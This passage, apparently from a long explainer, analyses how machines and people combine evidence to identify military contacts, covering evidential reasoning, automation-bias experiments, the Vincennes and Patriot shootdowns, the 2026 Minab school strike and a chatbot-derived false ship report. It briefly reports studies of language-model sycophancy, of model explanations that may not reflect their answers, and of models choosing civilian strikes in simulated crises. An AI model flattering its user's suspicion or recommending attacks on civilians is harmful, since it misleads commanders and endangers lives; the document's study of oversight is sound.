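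In one of Farrell's examples, the sensor estimates a contact's maximum speed as a bell curve. About 90 per cent of the curve lies in the range for fixed-wing aircraft, and the rest lies above the speed of sound, where the example allows only missiles. The computer puts a mass of 0.9 on "civil or military fixed-wing aircraft" and 0.1 on "missile". Flight 655 was flying at 380 knots (about 195 metres per second), well inside the fixed-wing range, so this step would have ruled out a helicopter but left both an airliner and a fighter possible.

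The next reading might be an intercepted radio signal that points to a military aircraft, fixed-wing or helicopter, with confidence c. To combine the two readings, the computer multiplies their masses and assigns each product to the hypotheses the two sets share. Here the only shared hypothesis is a military fixed-wing aircraft, which is assigned 0.9 × c. When two sets share nothing, the product goes to the empty set, which stands for "none of the listed hypotheses".

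Masses on sets are awkward to act on, so the last step converts them into betting probabilities. It splits each set's mass equally among its members and divides by the mass that is not on the empty set:

BetP(H) = [Σ m(A) / |A|, over all sets A that contain H] / [1 − m(∅)]

This step can hide doubt about a reading. In the signal example, Farrell assigns the remaining 1 − c to the empty set. It could instead go to the set of all hypotheses, which would mean that the signal might carry no information. The table compares the two choices for c = 0.7 when the signal is combined with the speed reading.

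| Where the remaining 0.3 goes | Mass on military fixed-wing | Mass on empty set | Betting probability of military fixed-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0.63 | 0.37 | 100% |
| All hypotheses | 0.63 | 0.07 | 82% |

With the first choice, the betting probability is 100 per cent however small c is, because the division removes all the doubt. A commander who sees only the betting probability would mistake a doubtful signal for proof.

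Farrell has good reason to keep the empty set, since a list of hypotheses may be incomplete. He borrows a well-known example in which two doctors assess the same patient. One gives a 99 per cent chance of migraine and 1 per cent of stroke, and the other gives 99 per cent for allergies and 1 per cent for stroke. Bayes's theorem multiplies and rescales these figures, which makes a stroke certain. Farrell's method puts 99.99 per cent on the empty set, a useful warning that something is wrong. But the betting probability of a stroke is still 100 per cent, so the warning helps only if the display also shows the empty set.

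A Bayesian can reply that the zero probabilities cause the problem. If each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of 0.1 per cent, taken from his own favoured diagnosis, the probability of a stroke falls to about 5 per cent. This is the same precaution as giving an airliner a small probability of producing a "Mode II" report. It does not reveal that a hypothesis is missing. A Bayesian system needs a catch-all hypothesis for that.

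The system also handles evidence that may belong to the wrong contact. Suppose one track is 90 per cent likely to be hostile and another is 10 per cent likely, and the two cross so closely that nobody can tell which is which afterwards. Farrell's computer gives each track a mass of 0.82 on "either" and 0.09 on each identity, so the betting probability of "hostile" is 50 per cent for both. A later reading that clearly belongs to one track can restore its earlier probability of 10 or 90 per cent. The "Mode II" signal on the *Vincennes* may have been evidence of this kind.

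When the evidence does not separate specific types, the output is a broader category. For the crossed tracks, it would be the category that includes both identities, with a betting probability of 100 per cent. This is true and quick to read, but a captain deciding whether to fire needs the 50 per cent figure.

### From a list of signs to a threat score

Identification leaves open how dangerous a contact is. Hammond took a threat model that Benavoli and colleagues had built for air defence and adapted it to ships. It is an evidential network, which resembles a Bayesian network but passes belief masses between its nodes. Its main rules are sums:

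hostile intent = evasive manoeuvre + 2 × fire-control radar + countermeasures + political climate + non-friendly

capability = weapon range + imminence of attack

threat = hostile intent + capability

Each sign of hostile intent scores 0 or 1, while weapon range and imminence score from 0 to 2, so the threat score runs from 0 to 10. The output is a betting probability for each threat score. The average score is about 0.7 when every sign is at its most peaceful and about 9 when every sign is at its most threatening. When nothing is known, all eleven scores are equally probable, so the average is 5. An unknown contact therefore ranks halfway up the scale, even in waters where nearly every contact is harmless.

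People still supply the judgements in this system when they write the rules. For example, someone decided that an active fire-control radar should count double. The rules allow scores from 3 to 6 for a contact like Flight 655 that is in a war zone and appears about to attack, but shows no evasion, fire-control radar or countermeasures. A commander can use such scores to rank contacts but can't compare them with an action threshold, because they aren't probabilities of hostility.

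The network should have the advantage of representing ignorance. Under one rule, if a contact does not answer an electronic "friend or foe" query, the crew can be 10 to 30 per cent confident that it is non-friendly. Hammond's formula turns this into a mass of 0.1 on "non-friendly", 0.7 on "friendly" and 0.2 on "either". A Bayesian network would need a single number, for which Hammond suggests 0.20. The betting probability calculated from these masses is also 0.20, because half of the undecided mass goes to each side, so the undecided 0.2 makes a difference only if the display shows it or further evidence arrives.

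A second rule gives the same 10 to 30 per cent to a contact that is not following a flight plan. Under the two rules as written, each sign alone makes the contact 20 per cent likely to be non-friendly, but both together make it only 8 per cent likely. This happens because each rule puts most of its mass on "friendly", so the computer treats a suspicious sign as evidence that the contact is friendly. The mistake is to state how probable hostility is after a sign. That figure already includes how rare hostile contacts are, so combining two such figures counts the rarity twice. A likelihood ratio leaves out the prior odds, so two ratios above 1 can only raise the probability.

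Hammond's published results for the most threatening case do not show this drop. They match, to four decimal places, a different reading in which each sign assigns 0.1 to "non-friendly" and leaves 0.9 undecided. On that reading, the two signs make the contact 60 per cent likely to be non-friendly. Two ways of encoding nearly the same sentence therefore give 8 and 60 per cent, and an officer watching the display could hardly detect the effect of the encoding.

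Hammond's revised model adds a term for firing constraints, such as a friendly ship nearby, which lowers a contact's priority. This may help a crew schedule its weapons, but it mixes diagnosis with the choice of action, and Edwards wanted to keep the two separate. A friendly ship beside a fighter does not make the fighter less likely to be hostile. Hammond cautioned that the rules were not necessarily the most accurate.

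### A person's verdict as one more reading

A machine that supplies its own likelihoods can still use human judgement. One method treats a person's verdict as a reading from another sensor. The designers measure how often the person says "hostile" when a contact is hostile and how often they say it when the contact is not. When the person says "hostile", the computer multiplies its odds that the contact is hostile by the ratio of the first rate to the second. Nobody has to state a probability, and a "hostile" verdict from someone who often raises false alarms automatically gets less weight.

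In the radar-screen experiment by Kaza and colleagues, these rates were 87 and 4.6 per cent for someone who followed the decision tree perfectly. A verdict of "hostile" from that person therefore multiplies the odds of hostility by 0.87/0.046, or about 19, and a verdict of "non-hostile" divides them by 0.954/0.13, or about 7. At the overloaded rates of about 75 and 20 per cent, the verdicts change the odds much less. The table starts from a machine's estimate of 20 per cent.

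| Person's workload | Probability of hostile after "hostile" | Probability of hostile after "non-hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten objects | 83% | 3% |
| 15 objects | 48% | 7% |

At an action threshold of 40 per cent, as in that experiment, a "hostile" verdict from either person would be enough to act on, but at 80 per cent only the less busy person's would be.

The person can also add "sure" or "unsure", and each answer then gets its own ratio. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2022) combined people's labels and confidence ratings for images with the scores of image classifiers. It found the combination could beat either people or machines alone if the two did not share too many mistakes. Robotics researchers have used the same principle in searches, turning a phrase such as "near the door" into a likelihood for each place the target might be.

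If the person has seen the machine's estimate, or both rely on the same faulty track, the person's verdict adds less evidence than its usual likelihood ratio suggests. Estimating the person's rates also takes many cases in which the truth is known. Among 100 harmless practice contacts, someone with a true false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent might easily raise two false alarms or eight, which would put the estimated likelihood ratio for "hostile" anywhere from 11 to 44. A crew that has just been shot at may also say "hostile" far more readily than it did during practice.

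With this method, the person gives one verdict per contact, rather than one likelihood ratio per report as in a PIP. That suits a short engagement, but he again has to combine the evidence in his head. The computer can correct for his average error, but not for a report he overlooks in a particular case.

### Language models as updaters

Sensor models and tables handle only the kinds of report their designers foresaw. A language model, a program trained to predict text, can at least respond to any report expressed in words. Researchers have mostly tested whether language models combine evidence correctly when given the likelihoods.

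In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) gave versions of ChatGPT a task much like the poker-chip experiments. A random procedure chooses one of two cages, each with a known mixture of balls, and the subject sees a sample and judges which cage it came from. Efficiency is the subject's chance of choosing correctly divided by the chance of choosing correctly using Bayes's theorem. People's efficiency was above 96 per cent.

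| Model | Efficiency compared with people's | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.1% lower in one experiment, 21.9% lower in a harder one | Often ignored the prior odds |
| GPT-4 | About the same | Chose the right method but made algebraic errors |
| GPT-4o | 1% and 3.5% higher | Mostly accurate |
| o1 | Close to 100% efficient in a limited test | Close to Bayes's theorem |

The high human score does not contradict the earlier findings of conservatism. At even prior odds, someone who gives each ball only half its proper weight still always chooses the more probable cage. Efficiency measures only that choice, but a commander with a threshold of 90 per cent also needs to know how large the odds are.

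These models are now old. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models from several release years on harder problems. In one, the model started with fixed prior probabilities and had to identify an invented type of protein from a series of experiments. The researchers compared its probabilities after each experiment with the correct ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes's theorem. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer where a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten items of evidence. When they could also write and run code, they came close to the correct answer even where no formula existed.

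Filbry and colleagues also looked for sets of stated probabilities that a bettor could exploit. If a model gives 0.6 to one event and 0.5 to the only alternative, betting at those probabilities means paying 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1. They asked a model related questions both in one conversation and in separate ones. The difference would matter in a command post, where two officers might ask the same system about the same contact from different consoles.

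*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families that had been through only the first stage of training, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem. *BASIL* (2025) tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by comparing a model's stated probabilities with those that Bayes's theorem requires. A sycophantic model would be dangerous on a ship, because a captain who said he suspected an F-14 could mistake the model's agreement for new evidence.

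These results matter less for Edwards's division of labour than they seem to, because they concern aggregation, the eleventh of his thirteen steps, which an ordinary program already does faster and without error. A model can pass every consistency test and still be badly wrong about how often an airliner ignores a warning.

### Language models as estimators

Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, use language models for the harder task of supplying the probabilities. A person draws the network and describes each node. A panel of simulated respondents with different personas then estimates every entry in the probability tables, and the program discards the extreme answers and averages the rest. The paper's example is civilian and models customers' willingness to consult an Ayurvedic doctor, which takes 99 probabilities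 for eight variables.

Using a language model to supply the likelihoods is attractive because it saves expert time. A yes-or-no node with four parents of three states each needs 3⁴, or 81, probabilities (the paper's introduction gives 27, which contradicts its own formula). An officer could spend a morning filling in one such table. A language model can fill in many, and the officer can then correct the implausible entries, as Rahul and Chowdhury allow.

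But the personas probably share many errors if they come from the same model, and averaging does not remove shared errors. The next step in the method doesn't remove them either. The program generates artificial data from the finished network and refits the tables to that data, which can only return the original estimates with some random variation because the data contain nothing new about the world. Rahul and Chowdhury say that none of this replaces real data and present it as a quick first draft.

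A navy could test a model's likelihoods as Phillips tested his newspaper editors. It would ask the model for likelihood ratios on evidence the navy has already counted, such as transponder codes and climb rates, and compare the answers with the counts. The cases would have to be unpublished, because the model might otherwise recall the answers. Rahul and Chowdhury cite a warning that models may have memorised well-known example networks, and a model tested on the *Vincennes* reports might likewise repeat the inquiry's findings. Even a good result would not show that the model's ratios for an enemy's intentions were right, since there are no counts to compare them with.

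### What is lost when nobody judges single reports

An officer has to read a report before estimating its likelihood ratio. Someone judging the "Mode II" signal on its own might have asked where the receiver was pointing, whereas a table would have given the usual ratio of 10. Reading the report is a safeguard, but an unreliable one, since nobody on the *Vincennes* asked in time. A machine connected to the receiver could have checked this automatically if a designer had thought of it. Machines can also flag conflicting sources or reports that are improbable under every hypothesis, which is the best use of Farrell's empty set, but they cannot flag a false report that looks ordinary.

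A system with fixed tables can store every reading and likelihood ratio, so an inquiry can repeat the calculation exactly and find the entry that decided the result. Fogarty could not do this for the captain's sixteen considerations. But the record shows only what value someone chose for that entry in port, not whether anyone thought it suited this contact.

Language models can write out their reasons, and Mu and colleagues used these explanations to find where the models went wrong. But the reasons a model writes may not explain its answer. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found priors, likelihoods and posteriors in models' internal activity, but could not determine whether they played any part in producing the answers. An inquiry should therefore treat a model's written explanation as a claim to check against the data.

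A compromise is to let the machine estimate every ratio and show a person only the large ones. In Edwards's warning-centre experiment, fewer than one ratio in a hundred was beyond 2.5, so one officer could easily have reviewed all the large ones. On a ship with four minutes, this may save no time. All three reports in the invented aircraft example have ratios of 3 or more, so the officer would have to review every one.

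## The person who approves or overrides

Edwards hoped that the commander would seldom or never veto the computer. But he conceded that the commander might be one more source of information. If so, the commander's agreement is a report, and we can calculate how strong it is as evidence.

### When approval adds information

Suppose a machine raises an alarm and a reviewer approves or rejects it. Let a be the probability that he approves when the threat is real, and b the probability that he approves when the alarm is false. Approval multiplies the machine's odds that the threat is real by a / b, and rejection multiplies them by (1 − a) / (1 − b).

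Both rates must come from cases in which the machine has raised an alarm, because a reviewer who recognises most airliners may still miss the few that triggered false alarms.

If a reviewer approves 95 per cent of true alarms and 40 per cent of false ones, his approval multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If haste makes him approve 90 per cent of false alarms instead, his approval multiplies those odds by only about 1.06. The table shows what happens to 100 alarms when 80 of them are true.

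| | Careful reviewer | Hasty reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms approved | 76 | 76 |
| False alarms approved | 8 | 18 |
| Probability of a threat after approval | 90% | 81% |
| True alarms rejected | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms rejected | 12 | 2 |
| Probability of a threat after rejection | 25% | 67% |

A commander who must be at least 85 per cent sure of a target before firing could fire after the careful approval but not after the hasty one. In both cases, the ship's log would show only that an officer had approved the target.

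Hasty review can do more harm than good. If the machine would otherwise fire on every alarm, the hasty reviewer prevents two mistaken engagements but blocks four justified ones, which is a gain only if a mistaken engagement is more than twice as bad as a blocked justified one. The careful reviewer also blocks four justified engagements but prevents twelve mistaken ones.

A hasty reviewer might instead approve nine alarms in ten without looking and judge the tenth as carefully as ever. His approval also multiplies the odds by about 1.06. But he rejects only alarms he has examined, so his rejection still divides the odds by 12, while a rejection from the hasty reviewer described earlier only halves them. A rejection from someone who usually approves may therefore deserve a great deal of attention.

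Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If five independent reviewers each pass 40 per cent of false alarms, only about one false alarm in a hundred would get past all five, although together they would also block nearly a quarter of real threats. If all five consult the same wrong database entry, they may pass the false alarm every time.

The usual example of a valuable veto is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes him as the person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. He doubted the warning because it showed only a handful of missiles, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more. In Bayesian terms, he judged that such a report would be improbable if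 an attack were under way, which the warning system had not taken into account.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, or missing something the machine leaves out when other available evidence shows it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the computer usually was. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of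 the time.

The figures show that a computer aid can make people worse at noticing what it misses. They do not measure whether the aid did more harm than good overall, because the experimenters planted its failures.

Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, applied these findings to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer offers a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She concluded that high levels of automation suit rigid tasks with reliable machines, but command in changing conditions needs operators who take an active part in the decision.

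One way to keep operators active is to display evidence instead of advice. In an aircraft identification task, Crocoll and Coury (1990) found that wrong advice hurt people's performance more than wrong information about the aircraft's status. This suggests that "climbing, Mode III" is a safer display than "hostile, engage", because an operator can check a climb against another instrument.

Telling people how often the machine is right may also help. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people decide whether to shoot at soldiers in a simulation, with and without an identification aid. Like real aids, the simulated aid could recognise friends with working transponders but labelled everyone else "unknown". The experimenters varied how often "unknown" soldiers were enemies and told only half the participants the figure.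 Those who knew it adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately.

The reliability figure gives the shooter his prior odds that an "unknown" soldier is an enemy. The odds are 4 to 1 if 80 per cent of "unknown" soldiers are enemies and 1 to 1 if half are. The experimenters could state the figure because they had set it, but an army in a new war has to guess it, and it changes whenever friendly troops move into the area.

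Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), studied who is most likely to follow a machine's advice. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. Participants made an identification, received advice that they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short familiarisation course could make officers trust AI more. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and they faced no consequences for mistakes.

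Holbrook and colleagues made the consequences more vivid in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images that marked some targets as enemies and others as civilians, then saw one of the targets again without its marking. They decided whether it was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire, then received a random recommendation from a robot before making a final decision. When the recommendation differed from their first decision, participants reversed that decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

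Random advice has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the correct response is to ignore it. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time at first, but changes their answer in two out of three disagreements with the advice, ends up right only 57 per cent of the time. The participants had some excuse, since people reasonably expect an adviser in an experiment to know something, and officers may expect the same of a system their service has bought.

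This experiment also weakens the case for the common proposal that reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants had done so and mostly deferred to the machine anyway. It would be better to have the machine use the reviewer's first answer as one more piece of evidence than to treat the second answer as an independent check.

A reviewer's task also depends on how many bad recommendations the machine makes. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models chose military actions for the countries involved. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90, so a reviewer would have had to catch nearly four times as many with LLaMA-3.1. The models' measured tolerance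 for civilian casualties also rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a reviewer who judged such a model by its early recommendations might trust it too much later in the crisis.

These were general-purpose models not adapted for military use, and newer ones have replaced them. The study also did not include human approvers, so it cannot show how many of the strikes an officer would have stopped.

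Most evidence from outside the laboratory is anecdotal. The journalist Katrina Manson described an American artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added language models. One person reviewing 5,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 17 seconds for each.

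The targeter's habit is understandable if the machine is usually right. When 99 recommendations in 100 are sound, accepting them all without looking is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. But at 5,000 recommendations a day, that is 50 wrong targets. The careful reviewer in the earlier calculation would let 20 of them through, and the hasty one 45. A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but it also gives the reviewer less reason to look for them.

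### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns

In four military cases since 1988, the failure lay in different parts of the system, and the evidence for each account varies in quality.

| Case | Data and machine output | What people did | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct altitude and transponder data, but no identification | Misread the data and passed wrong reports to the captain | Published official inquiry |
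| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Friendly aircraft classified as missiles | Fired on the classification | Published official inquiries |
| Minab school, 2026 | Outdated record of a military site | Approved the target | Anonymous officials, with the inquiry unpublished |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | False identification of cargo, reportedly by a chatbot | Circulated the report, then found the error | Four anonymous sources |

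The captain of the *Vincennes* acted as a reviewer when he approved his watch team's identification of the contact, although the ship's computer held data that contradicted parts of it. Fogarty attributed the errors largely to stress and to the unconscious distortion of data to fit an expected scenario. Once the team believed that the contact was an F-14, its members heard and announced what they expected from an attacking F-14.

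The captain could not easily check them, because most of his information came by voice from the same team. Crowe recommended redesigning the Aegis displays so that a commanding officer could assess a crucial contact quickly and independently. In the terms used above, Crowe wanted to lower b, the chance that the captain would approve a false alarm, by giving him evidence that did not come through that team.

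Unlike the *Vincennes* case, which supports relying more on the machine, two Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq support relying on it less. In March, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification covered missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq had. In April, another Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

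The crew had too little independent information to test the classification. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's query, and the missing reply was consistent with the system's mistaken classification. The battery also lacked the communications equipment needed to receive the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

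A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected. But the task force counted only nine missile attacks in Iraq and some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft, or about 4,600 sorties for every attack. On those numbers alone, a "missile" classification would be more likely right than wrong only if the software were thousands of times as likely to give it for a missile as for an aircraft. The comparison is rough, since many sorties never came near a Patriot. Still, the crews needed the prior odds as much as the classification, and the procedure gave them little reason to consider those odds.

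Calling this automation bias is only partly fair. The crew followed the machine as they were trained to, with about as little time as the crew of the *Vincennes* had and few ways to find contrary evidence. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, but if the communications had still been missing, this would have meant another person looking at the same wrong label.

### The Minab school strike

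On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings.

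The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. The only information about the causes comes from anonymous officials, who said the targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that an analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to that database. Other people reviewed the building several more times without updating the entry.

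Satellite images confirm that the record was out of date, so this part of the account is well supported. It also shows how little repeated approval can add. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help assess a target, but if they all start from the same entry, their agreement is little better as evidence than a single report.

Maven's role is less certain. The officials said it had condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes and that some staff at Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied on it too much. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

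Both claims could be true, because the software could work as its maker intended while its users drew a false conclusion from the absence of a flag. Suppose staff believed that Maven would flag 80 per cent of outdated records and never flag a current one. On that belief, the absence of a flag would multiply the odds that a record was current by 1/0.2, or 5. If Maven had no such function, the absence of a flag was not evidence that a record was current, and the correct factor was 1.

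The same officials described failures unrelated to software. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm reduction team from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. The team's checks include mapping a target's civilian surroundings, so it might have looked at evidence that the other reviewers did not. The Los Angeles Times noted that it is unclear whether its review would have been enough.

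Later reports have increased pressure for disclosure but added few facts. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the investigation report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The article also listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, but it took this from the earlier Bloomberg investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

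After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check could have found the 2019 remark only if somebody had connected it to the tool that held the remark.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed another case in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* on 18 September. An intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarised CNN's account, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft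 were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found it was wrong.

CNN's sources said an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as an official intelligence report.

The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also relied on CNN, so it adds no evidence. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done.

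If the account is right, using AI to format the report was as serious as the misidentification, because readers judge an official report partly by how reliable such reports usually are. Suppose the prior odds that a ship carries such components are 1 to 100, and that an official report of them normally has a likelihood ratio of 20. The report raises the probability to 17 per cent, which is enough to justify urgent investigation. A reader who knew that the claim came from a chatbot's reading of a manifest might give it a ratio of 3, which would raise the probability to only 3 per cent. The standard format hid the claim's source, so the reader could not tell which ratio to use.

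Keating called the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but that label applies only if the analyst neglected contrary evidence, and nobody has reported what else the analyst could see. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources are. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

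The case also supports human review, since people stopped the operation. They had a specific document to examine and, apparently, enough time to trace its origin. However, one success does not show how often reviewers catch false reports, because those that nobody questioned would not appear in the news.

### Rules on human judgement over force

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve every shot. For some weapons, deciding when and where to switch them on may be enough to meet the requirement.

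The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that protect a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to decide on each response.

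The directive governs weapon systems, so this scheme does not cover a program that recommends targets. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by people is not an autonomous weapon just because software suggested the coordinates. Every question about human judgement in this section could therefore apply to the Minab strike, even if the strike involved no weapon that needed senior review.

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the directive "absolutely needs updating", as The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reported. He was replying to Senator Joni Ernst, who had pointed out that the Pentagon was connecting AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions and wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Michael wanted the policy to recognise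 different levels of risk, not only to become stricter. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys.

Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They spoke on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, and included Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and the ethicist Joe Chapa. The commission's notice of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the loss of meaningful human control among its concerns. A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported a letter from Democratic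 lawmakers who feared that the department had put adoption ahead of governance.

Calculating how much evidence an approval provides supports the witnesses. A recorded click could have a likelihood ratio of 2.4 or 1.06, and only the reviewer's error rates on known cases can show which. The next section describes how to measure those rates.

Requiring approval can still be defended even when it adds little information, because it identifies somebody who must answer for the decision, and that person may refuse for moral or political reasons that no probability captures. But it may also punish people for errors they had no means of detecting. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as part of a car absorbs a crash. Holding an officer responsible is fairer, and more likely to improve his decisions, if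 he had time to examine the target and access to evidence other than the machine's.

### Redesigning oversight

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, argues that Western armed forces cannot use AI at full speed under their present form of oversight, and that they should redesign that oversight. The article notes that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision.

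That figure applies only if one team decides every case in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each target. Planners can also review fixed sites, such as buildings, before a war begins. The staff at Central Command were short of time partly because their superiors wanted so many strikes at once. A ship's crew facing a single incoming aircraft cannot gain time by adding teams.

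The article proposes that governments first agree which judgements must remain human. In British targeting practice, as the author describes it, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. For example, a lawful strike on a commander might wreck secret peace talks he is taking part in. A likelihood ratio cannot determine how much those talks are worth. In Edwards's scheme, people set such values ahead of time, but a payoff table written months earlier would not include the talks.

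The author also proposes a second AI program that would test the first one's recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria and show the commander any objections. This could make review faster and more thorough, because the commander would begin with reasons for doubt. But if the second program reads the same database, it will not flag the outdated entry. It can add information only if it has a separate source, such as a recent satellite image of the site.

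The article also acknowledges that software that sorts targets determines which options the commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saved. Another difficulty is that investigators must be able to reconstruct a decision. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a review worked out what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can follow how a system chose a target, the next inquiry will not be able to work out what led to the strike.

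When even a minute is too long, as with Michael's interceptor, the person has to make the judgement before the alarm. An officer can decide in advance which areas, periods and kinds of contact a weapon may engage, and switch it off when airliners are likely to appear. He is then deciding about the prior odds and the action threshold, and he can take hours over it. The Patriot cases show the danger of leaving such settings unchanged when the war differs from the one the designers expected.

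## How designs with a human in the loop are tested

The value of an officer's approval depends on how often he approves true alarms and how often he approves false ones. Only a test can measure those two rates, and a test needs a standard for judging which answers were right.

### What counts as a good diagnosis

Edwards rejected judging the system by whether it leads to the right decision, because a decision also depends on what is at stake. He then considered judging it by whether its diagnosis is correct, since a doctor who recognizes chicken pox seems better than one who calls it measles. But someone must first establish the correct diagnosis, either by a method people trust more or from information that arrives later.

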